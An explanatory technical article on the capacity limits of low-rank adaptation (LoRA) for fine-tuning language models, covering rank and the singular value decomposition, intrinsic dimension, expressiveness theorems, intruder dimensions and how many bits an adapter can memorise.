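# Capacity limits of low-rank adaptation for fine-tuning language models on complex, multi-objective goals

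## How low-rank adaptation works and what its capacity means

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method of fine-tuning a large language model, which means training an already trained model further for a particular task or behavior. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added numbers, called the adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA*, and Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call it the standard approach for fine-tuning large models. An adapter holds perhaps a hundredth as many numbers as the model it modifies, so there must be changes that it cannot make. It is hard to tell from this difference in size alone where that limit lies, or whether it matters for demanding goals.

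### Weight matrices and rank

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and most of its computation consists of multiplying these vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns an input vector with d_in entries into an output vector with d_out entries. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, which stacks many similar blocks. Li and colleagues count six weight matrices in each block of GPT-3: four in the attention module, which moves information between tokens, and two in the feed-forward module, or MLP, which processes each token separately.

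Full fine-tuning can change every entry of the model's weight matrices. It turns a matrix W into W + ΔW, where the update ΔW has as many entries as W. Every fine-tuned copy is as large as the original model, and training needs memory for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running statistics. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model.

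The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. Put more exactly, it is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to the matrix. Here is a 3×3 matrix of rank 1:

```
  1                         3   0   1
  2   ×  ( 3  0  1 )   =    6   0   2
 -1                        -3   0  -1
```

Each row is a multiple of (3, 0, 1). Used as an update to a weight matrix, this table would add (3x₁ + x₃) times the vector (1, 2, −1) to the output for an input (x₁, x₂, x₃). The change depends on the input only through 3x₁ + x₃, and it always moves the output along the same line. When 3x₁ + x₃ is zero, the output does not change. Adding a second product, say the column (0, 1, 1) times the row (0, 1, 0), gives a matrix of rank 2, which no single column and row can reproduce. The 3×3 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has the full rank of 3.

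### The adapter

LoRA replaces W by

W + (α/r)BA,

where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and W stays frozen. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank cannot exceed r. Multiplying an input by A squeezes its d_in entries into r numbers, and multiplying those by B spreads them over the d_out entries of the output. The bet behind the method, as Hu and colleagues put it, is that the change a model needs during fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank", far below the dimensions of its matrices. The constant α sets the strength of the update. Because of the division by r, the size of the update depends mainly on α and much less on the chosen rank, as He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, explain. (Papers differ on the letters. He and colleagues write AB where Hu and colleagues write BA.)

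At the start of training, B contains only zeros and A contains random numbers, so BA is zero and the first training step starts from exactly the pretrained model. Setting both matrices to zero would also do this, but then neither matrix would ever change. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined matrix, a table showing how the loss (the number that training lowers) responds to each entry. By the chain rule, the gradient is (α/r)GAᵀ for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A, where ᵀ marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Both gradients are zero if both matrices are zero. If B is zero and A is random, the first step changes B, and from then on A can change as well. Starting with a random B and a zero A would also work. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, compared the two and found that starting B at zero gives better results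 on average, probably because it allows larger learning rates.

Training adjusts r × d_in numbers in A and d_out × r in B, a total of r(d_in + d_out) per adapted weight matrix. The counts below are for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 weights.

| Rank r | Trained numbers, r(4096 + 4096) | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |

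The saving disappears at rank 2048, where A and B together hold as many numbers as W. (In the 3×3 example, a rank-2 adapter would need 12 numbers to change 9.) For a whole model, the count also depends on placement, meaning which matrices get an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. On the same model, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 is about as large as an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, so rank alone is a poor guide to size. The chosen rank is also only an upper limit on the rank of the learned update. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that training often leaves much of the permitted rank unused.

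After training, an operator can add (α/r)BA to W once and run the model at its original speed, or keep the adapter as a separate file. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on two of the attention matrices in GPT-3, which reduced the saved checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB.

### Three training signals

An adapter can learn from different kinds of training signal. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt x and a target text y, such as a summary of an article or a worked solution to a problem. Training raises the probability of each target token given the prompt and the target tokens before it. It does this by maximising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) over all target tokens and all pairs, so each target token provides its own training signal.

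Preference optimisation trains a language model using judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. One method first trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score s. The predicted probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is σ(s(a) − s(b)), where the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more probable. PPO limits the benefit of moving the probabilities far on one batch of answers, and practitioners usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the judged pairs directly, without a reward model or newly generated answers. For each answer, it computes m, the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under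 the model in training and under the starting model. It then lowers the loss −log σ(β(m_better − m_worse)), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward replaces the judge with a test, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward (the standard version also divides by the spread). If one answer in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. Without that division, the correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each, so training makes the correct answer more probable and the others less probable. When all four are wrong,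 every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO can also use a reward model's scores. With a checkable reward, an answer of a thousand tokens gets a single reward, whereas SFT would provide a thousand targets.

### Several objectives at once

A multi-objective goal is one with more than one score to raise in the same model. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual pair: a model that refuses every request harms nobody and helps nobody. The simplest way to train for both is a weighted sum, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, with weights that add up to 1. The list of weights (w₁, w₂) is the preference vector. Suppose four fine-tuned models score like this:

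| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 |

There is no reason to choose model S, since Q beats it on both scores. Among P, Q and R, a higher score on one objective always comes with a lower score on the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. With equal weights, Q has the highest weighted sum, at 0.70 against 0.65 for P and R. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, P has the highest. Choosing by weighted sum can also miss part of the front. If Q scored 0.62 on both objectives, it would still beat S and be on the front, but for every choice of weights either P or R would have a higher sum.

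A larger adapter cannot resolve a conflict between the objectives themselves. If some requests have no answer that is both fully helpful and fully harmless, a model of any size has to give up some helpfulness or some harmlessness. If the adapter's capacity were the limit, the best trade-offs from a rank-8 adapter would be worse than those from full fine-tuning on the same data. Detecting this gap requires a full fine-tuning run for comparison, and even then the gap may have a cause other than the adapter's size.

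### Four meanings of "capacity"

Researchers use "capacity" to mean at least four different properties, and they often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Expressiveness is the range of updates that an adapter can represent. A rank-1 adapter cannot produce the rank-2 matrix described earlier, however long it is trained. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) worked out what rank is enough for a frozen network to reproduce a given target network. For a plain stack of L linear layers, under a mild assumption about the weights, adapters of rank R on every layer can together correct an error of rank up to R × L, so depth partly makes up for low rank. For transformers, they prove that a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents a token) is enough to match any target model of the same size, again under mild conditions.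 At an embedding size of 4096, that means rank 2048, at which an adapter on a square matrix has as many parameters as the matrix itself. Fine-tuning may need a lower rank, because the guarantee covers every possible target, including models that have nothing in common with the starting one, while fine-tuning normally aims for a model close to it. Zeng and Lee also note that they prove only that a suitable adapter exists, and do not address whether training would find it.

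Storage capacity is the most information, in bits, that an adapter can hold about its training data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured it with sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so if the adapted model can encode a training sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be memorised. The paper summed these savings over the training set, repeated the experiment with sets of different sizes, and took the largest total as the capacity, which was between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. An adapter can reach this limit even when each fact in the data would need only a low-rank change on its own.

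Training can miss a good update even when the adapter has the capacity to represent it. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) studied this problem in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*. They assume that the best possible update has low rank, that the adapter's rank is at least as high, and that the loss is reasonably well behaved around that update. Under those assumptions, training can end either at the best update or at a bad one with high rank and large entries. They call the second outcome failing "loudly" because it is easy to notice. They argue that it is also unlikely, because training starts from BA = 0 and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps the update near there. Milder optimisation problems are easier to mistake for a lack of capacity. In some of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, and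 raising the rank did not help.

Finally, generalisation is how well the result holds up on data outside the training set, and extra rank may make it worse. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a variant of LoRA in which one of the two matrices keeps its random starting values. For an adapter of rank r trained on N examples, the gap between the error on those examples and the error on new ones is, with high probability, at most of the order of √(r/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from rank 16 to rank 64 doubles this bound, and bringing it back down takes four times as many examples. But the bound is for the worst case over all tasks and training algorithms. The paper's matching lower bound concerns the number of examples, not the rank, so the theory does not show that a higher-rank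 adapter will do worse on any particular task.

Adding objectives could strain an adapter in each of these ways. The rank of a sum of two matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so combining two rank-8 updates, one for each goal, may take rank 16, or no more than 8 if both use the same directions. The best joint update also need not be the sum of the separate ones. Data for a second goal needs additional storage unless it repeats what the adapter already learned from the first set. A run that balances two rewards may be harder to tune than a run with one. How much of this happens in practice has to be tested, and most tests of LoRA's limits have used one task at a time. It is therefore unclear whether a small adapter that suffices for one narrow task also suffices for several demanding goals at once.

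## Whether fine-tuning updates are really low-rank

Hu and colleagues offered LoRA's central assumption as a hypothesis, and the survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis still describes it as a postulate. It could mean that full fine-tuning produces low-rank updates, so an adapter leaves out only what was close to zero anyway. It could also mean that some low-rank update works as well as the full fine-tuning update, whatever the rank of the latter. LoRA needs only the second to be true. Most of the early evidence doesn't directly address either reading, because it concerns the number of trained parameters rather than the rank of the update.

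### Intrinsic dimension

The idea grew out of work on intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent adjustments needed to solve a training problem. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a toy model of 1,000 parameters. The loss is zero when the first 100 parameters add up to 1, the next 100 add up to 2, and so on for ten groups. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which the parameters can move from any solution without raising the loss, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

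Nobody can do this sum for a real network, so the paper estimates the answer by experiment. Let D be the number of weights and θ₀ their starting values. The experimenters draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, freeze it, and train only a list z of d numbers:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

All D weights can still change, but only along d random directions. The experimenters repeat the training with increasing d until the network performs well enough. In the toy problem, solutions first appear at d = 10, where there are ten equations in ten unknowns.

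"Well enough" means 90% of the performance of ordinary training. If the fully trained model is 85% accurate, the target is 76.5%. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues also tried requiring full performance, but the resulting dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as D. With the 90% criterion, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits. Across twenty such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and the measured dimension by a factor of only 1.33.

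Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran the same experiment with a pretrained language model as the starting point θ₀. An ordinary random matrix for RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, would have taken 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000, so they used a structured random projection that needs no stored matrix. They also set aside one of the d numbers per layer to scale that layer's change. One task, MRPC, asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples. The other, QQP, asks whether two questions mean the same and has about 363,000. These are the smallest dimensions that reached the 90% mark:

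| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large also determined the weights of a newly added output layer. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the dimension on six datasets every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily during pretraining and stayed higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. When they compared existing models, the larger ones tended to need fewer dimensions.

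Hu and colleagues cite both papers as the inspiration for LoRA, but a low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low rank. When d = 1, the update to each weight matrix is a single trained number times a fixed random matrix, which almost certainly has full rank. The 207-number update to RoBERTa-Large is therefore a full-rank change to its weight matrices. Conversely, a rank-1 adapter on a single 1,024 × 1,024 matrix trains 2,048 numbers. The experiment does support the idea that a pretrained model needs few adjustable numbers to learn a simple classification task.

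The 90% criterion is also lenient. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives 50%, so a model that reaches 76.5% has covered only about three-quarters of the distance from guessing to full fine-tuning's 85%. An adapter that trailed full fine-tuning by 8.5 points would look like a failure in any LoRA comparison. But random directions use parameters inefficiently, and Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true dimension is probably much lower than their estimates. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that such estimates depend on the chosen tolerance and on the optimiser. In its experiments, networks that kept only their largest weights and then trained further often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed. For a demanding goal, the lenient threshold is the bigger concern, since the last 10% of performance may take far more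 dimensions than the first 90%.

### The rank experiments on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of rank by training adapters of different ranks on GPT-3 for two tasks. In WikiSQL, the model writes a database query to answer a plain-English question, and in MultiNLI, it determines whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy in percent for adapters on the attention module's query matrices alone and on both its query and value matrices.

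| Rank | WikiSQL, query only | WikiSQL, query and value | MultiNLI, query and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 91.4 |
| 4 | 70.5 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| 8 | 70.4 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 64 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 91.4 |

Full fine-tuning scored 73.8 on WikiSQL and 89.5 on MultiNLI. Results on WikiSQL vary by about half a point between runs, so rank 1 on two matrices was as good as training all the weights. Rank mattered a little more on the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, where validation loss on a text-generation task fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16 and stayed flat up to rank 512.

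To find out what the extra rank contributed, Hu and colleagues compared the directions in a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter trained from the same model. Only the leading direction overlapped substantially, and they concluded that the others probably contain mostly random noise from training. But if a task has many equally good solutions, two runs could also learn different directions that are all useful, and the overlap would be just as low.

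Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, raises a different objection. Dividing by r in the scaling factor α/r makes the gradients shrink as the rank grows, so a high-rank adapter learns slowly and ends up no better than a low-rank one. If so, the flat columns in the table may reflect the scaling factor rather than a lack of benefit from higher rank, and Hu and colleagues may have concluded too early that ranks of 4 to 16 suffice. The objection does not affect the finding that rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, which has no such factor, on these two tasks.

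In the same paper, Hu and colleagues say that if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining data, retraining the whole model could certainly beat a low-rank adapter. Their experiments measured only the updates that LoRA learned, whose rank is capped by design, and not the rank of the update from full fine-tuning.

### The best approximation of a given rank

Measuring that rank takes some care, because the exact rank is nearly useless as a description of a trained matrix. A tiny amount of noise in the entries is enough to make it full. The useful question is how closely a matrix of low rank can approximate the update, and the singular value decomposition answers it. Every matrix M is a sum of column-times-row products,

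M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where the columns u all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors v. The singular values σ are positive and run from largest to smallest. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, stretched by σ₁. The squares of the singular values add up to the matrix's squared size, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries.

By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the closest matrix of rank r to M is the sum of its first r terms. The squared size of the error is σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …, and the largest error on any input of length 1 is σᵣ₊₁. No rank-r matrix N can have a smaller worst-case error. The vectors v₁ to vᵣ₊₁ span r + 1 dimensions, and N has only r independent directions, so N sends some vector of length 1 in that span to zero. M multiplies the length of every vector in the span by at least σᵣ₊₁, so the two matrices differ by at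 least σᵣ₊₁ on that input.

Suppose an update has singular values 10, 3, 1 and 1. Their squares, 100, 9, 1 and 1, add up to 111, which is the update's squared Frobenius norm. The best rank-1 approximation keeps 100/111 of this total, or 90.1%, and the best rank-2 approximation keeps 109/111, or 98.2%. If the four singular values were equal, the shares would be 25% and 50%.

The share of squared size doesn't measure how much the discarded part matters to the task. The rank-2 approximation has no effect on an input along v₃, so if the task depends on such inputs, it needs the missing 1.8%. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026), a theoretical preprint, gives conditions under which discarding part of the update increases the loss. The main one is that, near the best update, the excess loss lies between two fixed positive multiples of the squared distance from that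 update. An adapter whose rank is too low then has an excess loss on the order of the sum of the squared singular values it discards, which is 11 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 2 in the example, and more data cannot remove it. The condition requires the loss to rise in every direction away from a single best update. The toy problem, with its 990 free directions, does not meet it, and it is doubtful that a large language model does.

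### What an adapted network can express

The theorem covers one matrix, but a language model has many layers, and an adapter can change all of them. Zeng and Lee also give the exact error that remains for a stack of L linear layers, where rank-R adapters can together make a correction of rank R × L. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen layers. The best possible adapters leave a worst-case error of σ_{RL+1}, the (RL + 1)-th largest singular value of E. If E has singular values 10, 3, 1 and 1, a rank-1 adapter on one layer leaves an error of 3, rank-1 adapters on two layers leave an error of 1, and rank-1 adapters on four layers leave no error. The result assumes that the frozen matrices and certain intermediate matrices in the proof are invertible, which is true with probability 1 for matrices with random entries.

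For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero between layers, the sufficient rank is the width times the target's depth divided by the frozen network's depth. A frozen network with 24 layers of width 1,024 can imitate any 6-layer network of that width with adapters of rank 1,024 × 6/24 = 256. These adapters have twice as many parameters as the target network has weights. The proof also requires trainable biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. It makes them so large that no ReLU in the intermediate layers receives a negative value, so those layers behave like plain matrices.

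The transformer version leaves out skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and are used in practically every current language model. In that version, the rank needed is half the largest gap between corresponding blocks of the two models. This gap is itself a rank and is at most the embedding size. In small tests with networks of width 16, Zeng and Lee found that the error was near zero at rank 8, as their formula predicts, and at lower ranks when the frozen network had already been trained on the target's data.

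Training may still fail to find an adapter that the theorem guarantees. The proof builds the adapter from the target's weights, which aren't available during training. It also multiplies by the inverses of frozen layers, so if a layer shrinks some direction a thousandfold, the constructed adapter may have to enlarge it a thousandfold. Training starts from BA = 0 and takes a limited number of small steps, so it may not reach an adapter with such large entries.

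Writing the update as a product of two matrices also makes training harder, apart from limiting the rank. For a single linear layer with squared error, the loss is convex in ΔW but not jointly convex in B and A. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the first step changes the weights by −η(α/r)²GAᵀA, where G is the gradient for the full matrix, so any part of G outside the r random directions in A has no effect on that step. Zeng and Lee suspect that current training methods for LoRA are suboptimal, although in their ReLU tests ordinary training beat the constructed adapters at small ranks.

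### The measured rank of full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues (2024) tested the first reading of the assumption in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics and examined the singular values of the updates. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining 90% of the variance in these updates, the share of squared size computed above, took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. If a typical rank is 16, that means a rank between 160 and 1,600. An adapter of rank 1,600 on a 4096 × 4096 matrix would train 13 million numbers, 78% as many as the full matrix contains. So the first reading is wrong, at least for training of this kind.

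Some of this rank is probably incidental. Each token contributes one column-times-row product to a matrix's gradient, and a long training run adds up a huge number of these products, some useful and some noise. Weight decay also subtracts a small multiple of W from W at every step, which is a full-rank change that contains no information about the task. The loss in full fine-tuning doesn't penalise rank, so it doesn't discourage such changes. The singular values alone therefore cannot show how much of the update was necessary for the task.

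This leaves room for the second reading, in which a different, low-rank update performs as well. A small case shows how that can happen. Suppose that the only input that matters to the task is (1, 1), and that full fine-tuning has found the rank-2 update on the left:

```
 full fine-tuning     best rank-1            a rank-1
 update               approximation          substitute

   3   0                3   0                1.5  1.5
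   0   1                0   0                0.5  0.5

 output for (1, 1):
   (3, 1)               (3, 0)               (3, 1)
```

The approximation in the middle keeps 9/10 of the squared size but gets the second output wrong. The substitute on the right gives exactly the correct output for this input, although it is further from the original matrix (a squared distance of 5, against 1 for the approximation). Training an adapter is a search for matrices like the one on the right. So when the singular values of the update from full fine-tuning fall slowly, no low-rank matrix closely resembles that update, but one may still be able to replace it.

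Researchers have to train adapters and compare scores on each task to find out whether a low-rank update can match full fine-tuning there. The GPT-3 results are evidence that one could on WikiSQL and MultiNLI. In the runs of Biderman and colleagues, adapters of rank 16 and 64 scored below full fine-tuning on the code and mathematics tasks, where the measured rank of the full update was high. A good low-rank update may still exist for those tasks, because inadequate training of the adapters could also explain the gap.

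### Intruder dimensions

A substitute can match the full update on the task but differ on other inputs. For the input (1, −1), the full update above adds (3, −1) to the output and the substitute adds nothing. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in trained models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, on six classification tasks, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64, and brought the LoRA runs to nearly the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. They then compared the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrices with those of the pretrained ones.

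The LoRA models contained strong singular vectors that were nearly perpendicular to every pretrained one. The paper calls them intruder dimensions. They cannot be exactly perpendicular to all the pretrained vectors, which together span the whole space. But in RoBERTa-base, which has 768 dimensions, a vector spread evenly across the pretrained vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/√768, or about 0.04, with each.

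Measurements by Hu and colleagues on GPT-3 suggest how a low rank could produce such vectors. A rank-4 update to one query matrix had a Frobenius norm of 6.91. The pretrained matrix had a norm of 61.95 in total but only 0.32 in the directions of that update, so the update was about 20 times as strong there as the original weights. At rank 64, the ratio was only about 2. An adapter with few directions has to put its whole effect into them, and they can then outweigh much of what the pretrained matrix does.

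The practical concern is forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. According to Alderete and colleagues, the RoBERTa study shows that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. But in the same study, full fine-tuning reduced the model's language-modelling ability more than LoRA did on every task, even when both fitted the task equally well. LoRA's advantage therefore does not come merely from learning less of the task.

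The two findings are compatible, because the number of intruder dimensions depends on how the adapter is trained. When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter on MultiNLI, high rates produced many intruder dimensions and more forgetting than full fine-tuning. The scaling constant α also matters. With α fixed at 8, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank, including very large ones, and the researchers take this as support for setting α to twice the rank. At rank 64, an α of 8 multiplies BA by 1/8, while an α of 128 multiplies it by 2. A large nominal rank therefore does not guarantee that the adapter will behave like full fine-tuning.

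Two adapters with the same score on a new objective can therefore differ in how much of an earlier one they preserve. Rank also affects preservation, but the effect varies. Biderman and colleagues scored how much of its earlier ability a model retained after fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of code, the score was 0.617 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. In mathematics, an adapter of the same rank retained barely more than full fine-tuning, scoring 0.616 after 20 billion tokens against 0.613 after 16 billion.

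## How many bits an adapter can store

The rank of an update limits which changes an adapter can make, but an adapter can also fail because the data contains too much to remember. In a phone book, for example, each entry is easy to learn, but no entry helps with the next one, so a long enough phone book exceeds what the adapter can store. Researchers measure storage capacity in bits to find this limit.

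### Counting memorised bits

Any language model can serve as a text compressor. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for that token, which is 1 bit at p = 1/2 and 5 bits at p = 1/32. The code length of a sequence x under a model θ is the sum over its tokens:

H(x | θ) = −Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, θ)

A model that remembers x gives the tokens of x high probabilities, so the code length is short. Tan and colleagues used random tokens, so only memorization can shorten it. They took the method from *How Much Can Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026), which used it to measure whole models.

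Their sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carry 11 bits per token, or 704 in all. The number of memorised bits is therefore

mem(x) = max(0, 704 − H(x | θ̂)),

where θ̂ is the model with its trained adapter. If θ̂ gives every correct token a probability of 1/32, the code length is 320 bits and the adapter has memorised 384. With probabilities of 1/2, it has memorised 640. As a check, the researchers also score new random sequences that were not in the training set, and these should come out at about zero.

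The total number of bits stored rises with the size of the training set until the adapter is full. The table shows results for a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. The last column gives the result after 16,000 training steps.

| Sequences | Bits on offer | Stored after 2,000 steps | Stored after 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter |
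|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.56 million | 98% | 98% | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 1.13 million | 77% | 93% | 1.91 |
| 3,200 | 2.25 million | 28% | 54% | 2.22 |
| 6,400 | 4.51 million | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The adapter in the last row did learn something, although its measured capacity is zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on real text, so it assigns random tokens lower probabilities on average than uniform guessing would. Its code length starts at 1,068 bits per sequence, and the adapter has to remove 364 of them to reach the 704 bits of uniform guessing. The formula counts only reductions below that level. With 6,400 sequences, training lowered the code length of unseen random sequences to about 840 bits, but no training sequence got below 704. This is one reason Tan and colleagues treat their capacity estimates as lower bounds.

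### From whole models to adapters

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) gave the first widely cited figure for storage in language models, 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a university, an employer and three other attributes in varying wording. From the accuracy of the trained model, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored about these attributes. Models reached 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit per parameter after 100.

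Morris and colleagues obtained about 3.6 bits per parameter with random tokens. This doesn't contradict the figure from the biographies, which measures facts that a model can use to answer questions rather than verbatim memory. The training schedules also differed.

Tan and colleagues did most of their adapter measurements on a small GPT-style model with 2.2 million parameters, which they had pretrained on Wikipedia text. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained parameter and LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4, so the better adapters came fairly close. An adapter still stores far less in total, because it has only 12,288 parameters at rank 1 and 196,608 at rank 16.

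These figures depend heavily on the length of training. An earlier version of the paper, *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, stopped training at 16,000 steps and reported 1.71 bits per parameter at rank 1, 2.75 at rank 16 and at least 3.07 for full fine-tuning. In the current version, small models are trained for up to 256,000 steps, and the last doubling of steps still raised the measured bits per parameter by 2 to 7%. Numerical precision matters much less. Rounding a trained adapter to the 16-bit format bf16 removed about 1% of what it had memorised, so each 16-bit number holds two or three bits of information.

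All but one of the runs on the larger pretrained models lasted at most 16,000 steps. Adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter. Rank-1 adapters on the older Pythia models stored less: 0.73 bits on the 70-million-parameter model, 1.05 at 160 million and 1.32 at 410 million. These figures may not hold for other training setups or larger models. All the runs used one optimiser and one type of schedule, most of those on pretrained models were not repeated, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. Capacity per parameter may be different in a model fifty times that size.

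### One number in the frozen model

In the earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues also trained the same adapter on three copies of the small model with different frozen weights. The adapter memorised 98% of its data on the copy pretrained on Wikipedia, 79% on a copy pretrained on artificial text with simple statistics, and 29% on a copy with random weights. With full fine-tuning, the random copy memorised 99%. They concluded that an adapter can only reuse what the frozen model has already learned to represent, and that a random model contains little to reuse.

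The current version gives a different explanation. When the researchers added one trainable number that multiplies all the model's output scores, adapters stored more on the random model than on the pretrained one.

A rough calculation shows how the size of the random token vectors can limit storage. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last hidden vector with that token's vector, each of which has 192 entries. If the model normalises the hidden vector in the usual way, its length is √192, or about 13.9. The random token vectors have entries of typical size 0.02, so their length is about 0.28. The highest score any token can get is then about 13.9 × 0.28 ≈ 3.8. With the scores of the other 2,047 tokens near zero, the correct token's probability is at most e^3.8/(e^3.8 + 2047), or about 2%. Encoding the correct token therefore takes at least about 5.5 bits, compared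 with 11 bits if all tokens were equally likely, so even an unlimited adapter behind this output layer could store only about half of the data. Full fine-tuning avoids this limit because it can enlarge the token vectors.

Most of the large shortfall that looked like a lack of capacity therefore came from a fixed scale, which one extra parameter could correct. This result is also a reason not to apply one frozen model's bits-per-parameter figure to another.

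### Rising or falling with rank

On the 2.2-million-parameter model, storage per parameter rose between rank 1 and rank 16. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (November 2026) claims instead that each parameter stores less as the rank increases. Engram, a company that trains models for individual users, published this claim with a method for choosing the rank from the dataset. The method compares the number of bits needed to encode the dataset under the base model with the number an adapter can learn. Engram derives the second number theoretically for a single adapter and measures it for whole transformers, whose nonlinear behaviour the theory doesn't cover.

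Both groups count bits through code length, but on different data. Engram generates datasets with a chosen code length under the base model. Tan and colleagues use uniform random tokens, to which a pretrained model assigns lower probability than uniform guessing would. Their adapters must therefore bring the model's predictions up to chance level before the formula counts any memory, and this affects the smallest adapters most. In the earlier version of their paper, which used a different, weight-sharing adapter design, adapters with only 4,096 parameters never reached that level.

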